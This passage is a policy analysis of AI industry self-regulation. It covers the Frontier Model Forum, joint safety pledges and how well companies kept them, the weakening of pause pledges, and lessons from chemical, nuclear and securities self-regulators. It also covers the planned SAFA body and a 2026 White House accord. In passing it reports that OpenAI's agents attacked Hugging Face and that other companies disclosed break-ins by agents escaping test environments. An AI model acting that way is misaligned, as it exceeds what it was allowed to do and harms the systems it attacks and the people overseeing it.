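The Forum did some of its most substantial work after government pressure eased, beginning with the information-sharing agreement of March 2025, two months after Biden's AI order was revoked. No American law required rival companies to warn one another, and because they share the information privately, the agreement did little for their image. By 2026 the Forum's website also listed a workstream on nuclear risks that it had not listed in 2025.

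This is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that the Forum exists to impress Washington. It is weaker evidence against other versions, because Washington was never the only audience. While Congress was debating how to freeze state laws, California was drafting SB 53 and the European Commission was overseeing the code of practice. A company that needed a safety framework for the EU and California had practical reasons to pay for briefs on safety frameworks. A company that wanted federal law to override state laws in 2025 would also have found it useful to say that a voluntary system already worked.

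Inertia also makes this test less conclusive. If the three-year funding commitment the Forum asks of new members also applied to the founders, their dues were settled until the middle of 2026, regardless of changes in the White House. Lawyers had presumably been working on the information-sharing agreement long before January 2025, and the Forum paid for the November 2025 grants with money donors had already promised. New organisations also tend to produce more in their third year than in their first, so steady output could hide a loss of enthusiasm.

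The Frontier Model Forum's language changed, though the subjects of its work hardly did. In its letter of September 2024, the Forum described itself as advancing the "safe development and deployment" of frontier AI. In March 2025, writing to the new administration, it changed "safe" to "secure" and began a recommendation with "As the first Trump administration recognized". Most organisations flatter whichever government they write to. Six months later, *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) used "safe development" again, but *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) returned to "secure".

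The members' requests for legislation changed much more. OpenAI's chief executive invited regulation in 2023. The company then opposed a state bill in 2024, asked for voluntary arrangements and federal override of state laws in 2025, and wanted mandatory rules by September 2026. Each position suited what Washington was likely to do at the time. By then, federal pressure had returned. In 2026 the government's testing centre, CAISI, announced agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Trump signed a revised version of the order he had dropped in May, and a former White House official argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that it amounted to compulsory licensing with unpublished standards. A developer facing unpredictable vetoes might well prefer a statute.

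Anthropic's record is steadier. It gave qualified support to SB 1047, opposed the freeze on state laws and endorsed SB 53. It took all three positions before the accidents of 2026, and two of them while federal pressure was low. This is some evidence that one founder of the Forum did not treat it as a substitute for law, although SB 53 mostly required Anthropic to continue what it was already doing.

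None of this can show what would have happened without the Forum. The visible failures have other explanations. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after companies opposed it in their own names. Utah's frontier AI bill cleared a House committee without dissent but failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in 2026 after xAI, which is not a Forum member, and the Justice Department both sued, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. When the Great American AI Act appeared, Transformer expected it to fail because House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a success before the elections and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

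An official in 2024 might also have decided not to draft a bill because the Forum seemed to be handling the problem, and nobody keeps a record of such decisions. Researchers could look for these cases by interviewing legislative staff, especially in states that considered frontier safety laws and dropped them. Whether the founders commit to funding the Forum beyond the summer of 2026 would also be informative, since they would be deciding with binding law already in force in Europe and California and more on the way.

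## Whether the companies kept the promises they made together

Since 2023 the leading AI developers have made several joint promises about safety, and for most of that time no law required them to keep any. If they kept the inconvenient promises, officials can use a joint statement to judge how its signatories are likely to behave. But if they kept only the convenient ones, officials can learn little from the statements, and a legislator who accepted them instead of passing a law made a mistake.

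The Forum fulfils one of these promises. In July 2023 seven companies told the White House that they would "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards, and four of them launched the Forum five days later. But this was one of the easiest promises on the list to keep, and the four companies had probably planned the Forum already.

### Three sets of promises

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test new models, to "work toward" sharing information about risks, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to mark AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to report what their models can and cannot do, to study harms to society such as discrimination, and to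 use AI against problems such as cancer.

Some of the commitments are worded so loosely that nobody could identify a breach. For example, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any yet released. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies meant to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

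The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more demanding. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. The signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep its risks below those thresholds. The sixteen original signatories included all six members of the Forum, along with xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. According to Longterm Wiki, the list later grew to 20, including Nvidia.

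On 9 November 2026 ten companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, an initiative of President Emmanuel Macron. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists them as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. France, Canada, Norway, the Netherlands, Finland, Bahrain and four civil-society groups also signed. BetaKit reported that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not. Japan and the United Kingdom joined the video conference. The dpa-AFX report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* does not list either as a signatory, but Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan as one.

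Developers promised in Paris to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate them, build in ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

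| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | 10 |
| Forum members that signed | All six | All six | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Some that did not sign | xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba | DeepSeek and Alibaba (not among the first 16) | Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI |
| Most demanding promise | Outside testing of major new models | Hold back any model whose risks stay above the threshold | Outside evaluation and a means of shutting models down |
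| Deadline | None | Frameworks due by February 2025 | None |

None of the three carried a penalty. The French presidency's communiqué on the Paris call gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work", because it hadn't worked before.

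### How the companies did on the White House list

Whether the companies kept their earlier promises depends a good deal on the promise. Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

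| Forum members | Score | Other signatories | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | IBM | 53% |
| Anthropic | 80% | Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each |
| Google | 77% | Cohere | 43% |
| Microsoft | 73% | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each | Apple | 13% |
| Average | 74% | Average | 41% |

(The list in the paper gives Adobe 36.7%, but the paper's averages come out right only if Adobe scored 50%.)

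Companies did best where keeping the promise also helped them sell. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which is hard to tell apart from advertising. They did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and none got full marks. The paper's results section gives this average as 22.9%, but with those scores it could not exceed 21%. Their second-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who find flaws. This is surprising, since a company gains nothing by offering a reward in secret.

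Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every risk on the White House list, and only they had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. The eight companies that made audio or image models averaged 84% for marking AI-generated content. The average across all companies was 92% because the other half, which made no such models, automatically received full marks.

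These scores measure what a company has published about its conduct, which may differ from the conduct itself. A firm with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero on protecting model weights, and some silence about security is sensible. Some scores may also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave points for helpful steps even when a company did other things that undercut them. Meta's partnerships with child-protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. Some firms also signed promises that hardly applied to them, since a company that mostly uses other companies' models has few weights to guard.

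The scores also don't show whether a company changed its behaviour or was already doing what it promised. If half of OpenAI's 25 points were for existing practices, the promise produced only the other half. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they had done differently as a result. The White House deal included no such reports.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

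At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers had made an earlier promise, to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet given the institute that access by late April 2024. Governments later got more access, at least in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the American institute by the end of 2024 and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar ones in 2026. The developers therefore seem to have been slow rather than unwilling, though a delay of up to three years is long for this industry.

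The Seoul promise is easier to check, because a safety framework is a public document with a due date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine developers, including seven of the original Seoul signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had not, and the institute told Mistral to publish a full one. The Index used evidence up to 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. Mistral nevertheless signed the Paris call that November.

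Five out of seven is a decent rate for a promise without a penalty, but publishing a document was the least of what the companies had promised. The Seoul text also requires that outsiders or the company be able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold, and that companies assign responsibility for acting on it. The institute found frameworks that lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker:

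- At OpenAI, the leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group.
- At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could halt a release without the executives' agreement.
- At xAI, no procedure connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

The xAI case comes closest to a plain breach, because the Seoul signatories promised "explicit processes" for exactly that situation.

### What the Index measures

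The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked seven academics and advocates to grade each company in six areas. They used 37 indicators, public documents and answers to a questionnaire. Each reviewer chose how to weight each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0.

| Company | Forum member | Score, summer 2025 | Score, summer 2026 | Grade, 2026 |
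|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not rated | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | No | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | No | Not rated | 0.33 | F |

A low grade does not by itself mean that a company broke a promise. The reviewers graded companies against their own view of what was adequate, so a company could keep every modest promise it had made and still fail. No company scored above a D+ for dealing with threats to humanity's survival, which reflects how far the whole industry falls short of what the reviewers want. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also cautioned that the scores do not certify that any particular model behaves safely in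 use.

The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C reflects seven similar opinions or a panel split between As and Fs. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. A panel with a stake in the policy debate may grade the whole industry lower, but that would affect the ranking less than the grades. The evidence also ends a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the scores of OpenAI and the other companies that later disclosed break-ins don't reflect those incidents.

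### Members against non-members

Forum members averaged 74% on the White House commitments, against 41% for the other signatories. In the 2026 Index, the four rated members averaged 2.07, against 0.64 for the other five companies. Every member outscored every non-member in both studies. A defender of joint bodies could reasonably cite these results, and Wang and colleagues called the separation striking.

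The scoring method creates part of the gap on the White House commitments. Seven companies earned a point for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, largely because they were in the Frontier Model Forum. That point is worth 3.3 percentage points, so it explains only about a tenth of the gap of nearly 34 points.

A larger problem is that companies that join the Forum may already be careful before they join. To be admitted, they must have published guidelines on evaluating risks and must support outside research, which would already have earned them points under the scoring. All six members were also among the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments, and those seven averaged 69%, against 45% for the companies that signed in September 2023. Inflection, the only one of the seven outside the Forum, scored 37%. That is consistent with membership making a difference,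 but Inflection is a single company and much smaller than most of the members.

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum later than its founders, in May 2024, so a researcher could score them before and after joining. But they signed the Seoul commitments the same month, so nobody could say whether joining or signing had caused any improvement.

Changes in the companies' scores over time can't be clearly attributed to the Forum either. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI scored above Meta, which had been a Forum member for more than a year. A year later Meta had moved up and xAI had fallen sharply, although neither had joined or left. Changes inside the companies, such as new leadership priorities, must explain much of that movement.

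### The pledge to pause

The most demanding joint promise was to hold back any model that could not be made safe. Anthropic had already made this promise alone in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. It later described the policy as its version of the plans that companies promised in Seoul.

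Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's reason was that if it stopped alone, rivals with weaker safeguards would carry on and set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its place at the frontier, where it does its safety research.

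Whether this argument works depends on how much Anthropic's presence changes what its rivals do. Suppose that its next model would add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and that its rivals' models would add 5 if Anthropic stopped. If Anthropic's research and example would reduce the rivals' 5 points to 4, the total would be 6 if it carried on and 5 if it stopped, so it should stop. If they would reduce the rivals' 5 points to 2, the total would be 4 if it carried on, so it should carry on. Nobody has measured this influence, and a company with billions of dollars at stake is badly placed to estimate its own. Any developer that thinks it is more careful than the others can make the same argument, and most of them probably think that.

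The reviewers for the Index called the industry's retreat a "moving goalpost" and told Anthropic to reverse the change. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, said of companies' new systems that they were "planning to release them even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates Anthropic's policy, which still provides for a pause when the company is well ahead. But if the leading developers are only a few months apart, that condition may usually not be met.

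Whether Anthropic also broke the Seoul commitments depends on how one reads them. The pledge to hold back a model made no exception for competition. But the signatories reserved the right to change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", as long as they gave their reasons publicly, and the pledge is in paragraph IV. Read literally, this let a company abandon the most important Seoul promise and still comply by explaining why. A critic could answer that "approaches" means methods and not the promise itself, which seems the more natural reading.

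According to the Index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally, and some of the four had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. All four belong to the Forum. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

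Conditional pledges can prevent one another from taking effect. If three developers are each within two months of the others, and each promises to pause only when three months ahead, none will pause, even if all three would prefer that everybody stopped. A joint body is the obvious place to solve this, since its members could agree on one threshold at which all would stop. The Forum has published a brief on biological thresholds but has never accompanied it with a joint promise to stop. Doubts about antitrust law are a fair excuse for some of that delay, but they do not explain why the companies weakened promises each had made separately.

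When OpenAI withheld a model and Anthropic postponed training in the autumn of 2026, neither was keeping a joint promise.

### What a published promise is worth to outsiders

Defenders of voluntary commitments reasonably reply that people can complain about a broken promise only if somebody made it. Wang and colleagues, for example, could score the companies only because there was a list of commitments to score them on. The law firm DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) argued that the commitments provided "some measure of accountability" while the government slowly worked on binding rules, and might serve as a framework for later action.

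Legislators have also used the promises. California's SB 53 adopted the promise to publish a safety framework, which most companies were already keeping. It has no equivalent of the promise that companies were abandoning, to hold back a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a model, but it has not passed.

Courts are less likely to help, because a company that announces a policy change, as Anthropic did, has not deceived anyone. Announcing the change makes the broken promise visible, but it also protects the company legally.

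Publicity seems to have had some effect on the companies' safety documents and much less on commitments that could delay a product. All four Forum members in the Index scored higher in 2026 than a year earlier, though the institute had changed its indicators in between. Several also published fuller frameworks, but they did so as American and European legal deadlines approached. Over roughly the same period, all four weakened their pledges to pause.

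The Paris call will be easier to judge if its public repository ever opens. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI release new models every few months, so within a year the repository should contain evaluation results for several of these models, in a format that lets outsiders compare the companies. If it is still empty when the next summit issues a declaration, Martin-Bariteau will have been right about at least this promise.

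## Whether industry self-regulation works without a public enforcer

Chemical manufacturers, nuclear operators and stockbrokers all set up bodies to police themselves long before AI companies did. The chemical industry's programme had no explicit penalties at first. Nuclear operators inspect one another, but a federal regulator also oversees them. The brokers' organisation can expel a member from the business, but it answers to a government agency. Their records give a rough idea of what the Forum and its planned successor, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would need to work.

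### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster also hurt the reputation of other chemical companies. Canadian producers responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and in 1988 the main American trade association made it a condition of membership. Members accepted codes of practice on matters such as pollution, accidents and emergency planning. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. No outsider had to check these reports, and the association set no explicit penalty for falling short.

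In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme made its members cleaner. They studied roughly 1,500 chemical firms between 1987 and 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories must report what they release. They weighted the releases by toxicity, because some chemicals do far more harm than others, and compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

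Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Members could still truthfully advertise falling emissions. For example, if they cut their releases from 120 to 96 while other firms went from 100 to 70, they could announce a 20% reduction without mentioning that the other firms had achieved 30%. King and Lenox concluded that an industry will struggle to regulate itself without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can join for the reputation and change little.

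Members chose to join, which weakens the comparison. Dirtier companies might have had older plants that were harder to clean up, and might have improved slowly whether or not they joined. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used statistical methods meant to correct for this, with data up to 2001. They found a worse result for the programme, with members' plants releasing about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside it.

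But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that Responsible Care made accidents at members' plants about two-thirds less likely. The programme had no more power to punish carelessness about explosions than about emissions. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and brings lawsuits, so a manager who learns a better way to prevent one has good reason to use it. Routine emissions within the legal limits cost the company very little.

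If that explanation is right, an AI body without penalties might be quite good at spreading methods for keeping AI agents inside their test environments, because a break-in embarrasses the company responsible and may land it in court. It would be bad at getting a company to hold back a profitable model. The companies' record fits this fairly well, since they improved their safety documents while weakening their pledges to pause.

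The American association later required members to have outsiders certify their management systems. In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) compared four industry programmes and found signs that those without real sanctions attracted the more polluting firms. The forestry programme, which had gone further than the American association by expelling members, attracted cleaner firms.

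### INPO and the nuclear operators

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every operator of a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed that the public would not forgive another serious accident, whichever of them caused it. Federal law also requires the operators of all other large reactors to help pay if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, and each could owe more than $150 million per reactor.

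INPO works through several kinds of pressure:

1. About every two years, a team of institute staff and engineers on loan from other operators spends a couple of weeks at a plant and watches people work.
2. The institute rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.
3. The industry's chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers.
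4. The operators' mutual insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.
5. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can fine an operator or close a plant.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the last of these matters. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, acted only after the regulator stepped in. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on shift in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then sent Philadelphia Electric a damning assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

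Nuclear plants did become more reliable. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to roughly one by the mid-1990s. It is hard to say how much the institute contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators earn more when their reactors keep running. Since every operator joined, nobody can compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry.

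The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations keeps its reports from the public. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff can read them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold them. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff franker with inspectors, and it is tolerable because a regulator with legal power sees the results. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also exchange warnings confidentially, but no regulator sees them.

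INPO's private rules also once took the place of public ones. In 1985 the NRC endorsed the institute's system for accrediting training programmes and held off writing binding rules. An appeals court ruled in 1990 that Congress had called for binding requirements, and the NRC issued a training rule in 1993. The rule made training a legal duty but let the institute keep its accreditation role, so the industry lost little.

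Problems can get past both industry and public inspectors. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither the institute's inspectors nor the NRC's had noticed it.

### FINRA and the brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for SAFA, is a private, non-profit organisation, but its power comes from law. A 1938 statute let associations of securities dealers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the markets, and a broker that deals with the public must now belong to one. FINRA examines more than 3,000 firms, and can fine or suspend them or bar people from the industry. Its members fund it through fees. The SEC approves most of its rules, hears appeals against its penalties and inspects its work.

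Brokers effectively have to belong to their self-regulatory body, so they can't escape a penalty by resigning. But an AI developer could resign from the Frontier Model Forum and keep selling the same models.

In 1996 the SEC concluded that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed to police its own dealers. Two years earlier, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz had noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The association accepted a censure and agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. Without a supervisor, a body run by dealers would have had little reason to discipline its most important members.

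Public supervisors fail too. The SEC received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff over 16 years but never uncovered his investment fraud, the largest in history. FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, also missed it, although his brokerage was a member.

### The conditions that recur

Three industries are too few to settle what makes self-regulation work, but a larger study points to the same conclusion. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel followed American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some plants had promised the government that they would check themselves for violations and report them, and the study examined which of these went on to comply better.

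Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records, which most need to improve, were also significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

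Their finding about threats is compatible with the research described earlier, which holds that firms act voluntarily only under the threat of a law, though the two seem to conflict. A threat may lead more companies to make promises, but many of those companies promise only to make the threat go away, and it takes monitoring to keep them to their promises afterwards.

These cases suggest four conditions for effective self-regulation: inspection by outsiders, sanctions, a credible regulator, and accidents at one member that harm the rest. Responsible Care met the last condition after Bhopal but still did not make its members cleaner. The conditions also depend on one another, as a small example shows.

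Suppose a safety measure costs a company 20 a year. Skipping it adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the company 1,000 and the rest of the industry 3,000. The company saves 20 and expects to lose only 10, so it skips the measure. The other companies together expect to lose 30, so they have good reason to stop the company from skipping it.

Suppose a company saves 20 by skipping a safety measure but expects to lose 10 as a result. If inspectors catch half of the companies that skip it, any penalty above 20 is enough to deter them, because half the penalty plus the 10 exceeds the saving. But if the industry body can do no more than expel the company, and membership is worth only 5, expulsion adds just 2.5 to the expected loss and the company still skips the measure. If a regulator would respond to the expulsion by reviewing everything the company released, costing it another 100,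 the expected loss rises to 62.5 and the company complies. The regulator rarely has to act in this example, because the company complies if it thinks a review is likely.

### How SAFA came about

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI backed by the American government, which could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, ETV Bharat reported. The Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet the safety of AI models with input from the industry, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said the industry and the administration could soon converge on such a body, and warned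 that design choices then being made would decide whether it worked.

They did not converge. The Information reported on 24 September that the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but that the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, written for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes that report in detail. This was a different order from the one on voluntary reviews that Trump dropped in May. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg's position is that no public or private body should govern AI and that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products.

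The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government took further action. The companies decided to set up the body themselves.

This history counts against the simplest version of the charge that joint bodies exist to head off regulation. The three founders of SAFA had asked for a public supervisor, and two companies that were not part of the plan helped stop it. The founders may still benefit from the outcome, since legislators who would rather not act can now point to SAFA. The order of events was the opposite in the securities industry, where Congress passed the statute first and the dealers' association then registered under it.

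### What SAFA would do, and what nobody has settled

According to 李, SAFA would have four main functions:

- supporting tests of models by third parties before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- accrediting independent auditors and audit firms.

The work on existing promises could be the most useful, because common definitions would let outsiders identify breaches of the vaguer promises. Accrediting auditors would matter nearly as much, because companies are about to start hiring them and there is no accepted standard for their work. None of the reported functions includes the power to fine a company, suspend it or stop a release.

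The planners disagreed about whether SAFA should test models itself. The government's testing centre, CAISI, already does some of this. Some planners thought it lacked the resources to keep up, and some wanted SAFA to add to CAISI's tests. They had not decided how the two would divide the work. If both tested the same models, a developer might quote whichever result it preferred. If SAFA tested a model and CAISI never saw the results, the government would know less than the industry about the most dangerous systems. SAFA could avoid this with little extra effort by letting the government read its reports, as INPO does with the regulator.

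SAFA's membership and scope were also undecided. 李 reported that Meta and many developers of open-weight models would probably stay outside the first round of evaluations. SAFA could cover them later if their models reached a certain level of capability, defined by benchmarks that SAFA would write. Some people in the industry therefore feared a barrier to competitors, especially open-weight developers, who might have no say in writing the standards. Leaving those developers out is also a problem, because testing before release matters most for models that cannot be withdrawn afterward. The obvious compromise is to give them seats on the committee that writes the benchmarks, though a company that rejects coordination altogether, as Meta does, may not take one.

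The planners had discussed several people who might lead the body. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, to be chief executive, and had also approached Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. 李 adds Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg, and names Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers. The planners had not yet contacted some of these people. The list is politically balanced and includes expertise, but it also shows how few experts are fully independent of the developers. METR relies on developers such as Anthropic for access to the models and data it reviews, and Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation while advising CAISI.

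The companies have not said publicly who will pay for SAFA. If three sponsors split the budget equally, any one could threaten to withdraw its share after a bad result. FINRA doesn't have this problem, because a broker that stopped paying it would have to stop trading.

In early December 2026 SAFA was still a plan, and most reports gave a launch date of late 2026 or early 2027. In October one news aggregator claimed that the companies had formally launched it, but no company announcement or other outlet confirmed this. On 3 December, in talks with the government, six companies, including all three of SAFA's sponsors, agreed to coordinate their work on safety controls and auditing through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. This also suggests that SAFA wasn't yet operating, since auditing standards are part of what it is supposed to provide.

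### The White House accord

Those six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) were meeting because of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they had signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

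According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, each company promised strong internal controls to monitor what its models can do, an internal team to run them, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the team. The accord leaves room for federal legislation later, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*.

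Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). That describes INPO better than it describes the accord. Under the accord's published commitments, no company inspects another. Each hires its own auditor and reports to its own board. This arrangement is much closer to what Zuckerberg wanted than to what Hassabis proposed, which may be why Zuckerberg and Huang signed the accord after opposing a regulator.

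The design resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The Act requires listed companies to assess their internal controls and to have an independent audit committee on the board. It also made it a crime for executives to certify accounts they know to be false, and created a public board to inspect auditors, because companies choose and pay their own auditors. The accord includes similar controls, an auditor and a committee, but no criminal penalty for false certification and no public board to inspect the auditors.

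Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, raised the question of enforcement before the White House had released the pact's text. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. The force had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

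The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the force met the signatories and the White House published some. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report, gives these dates:

| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
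| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The meeting does make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on January 1 whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the auditors are due a month before the standards they are supposed to audit against, so a company could tailor its standards to what its auditor had already found.

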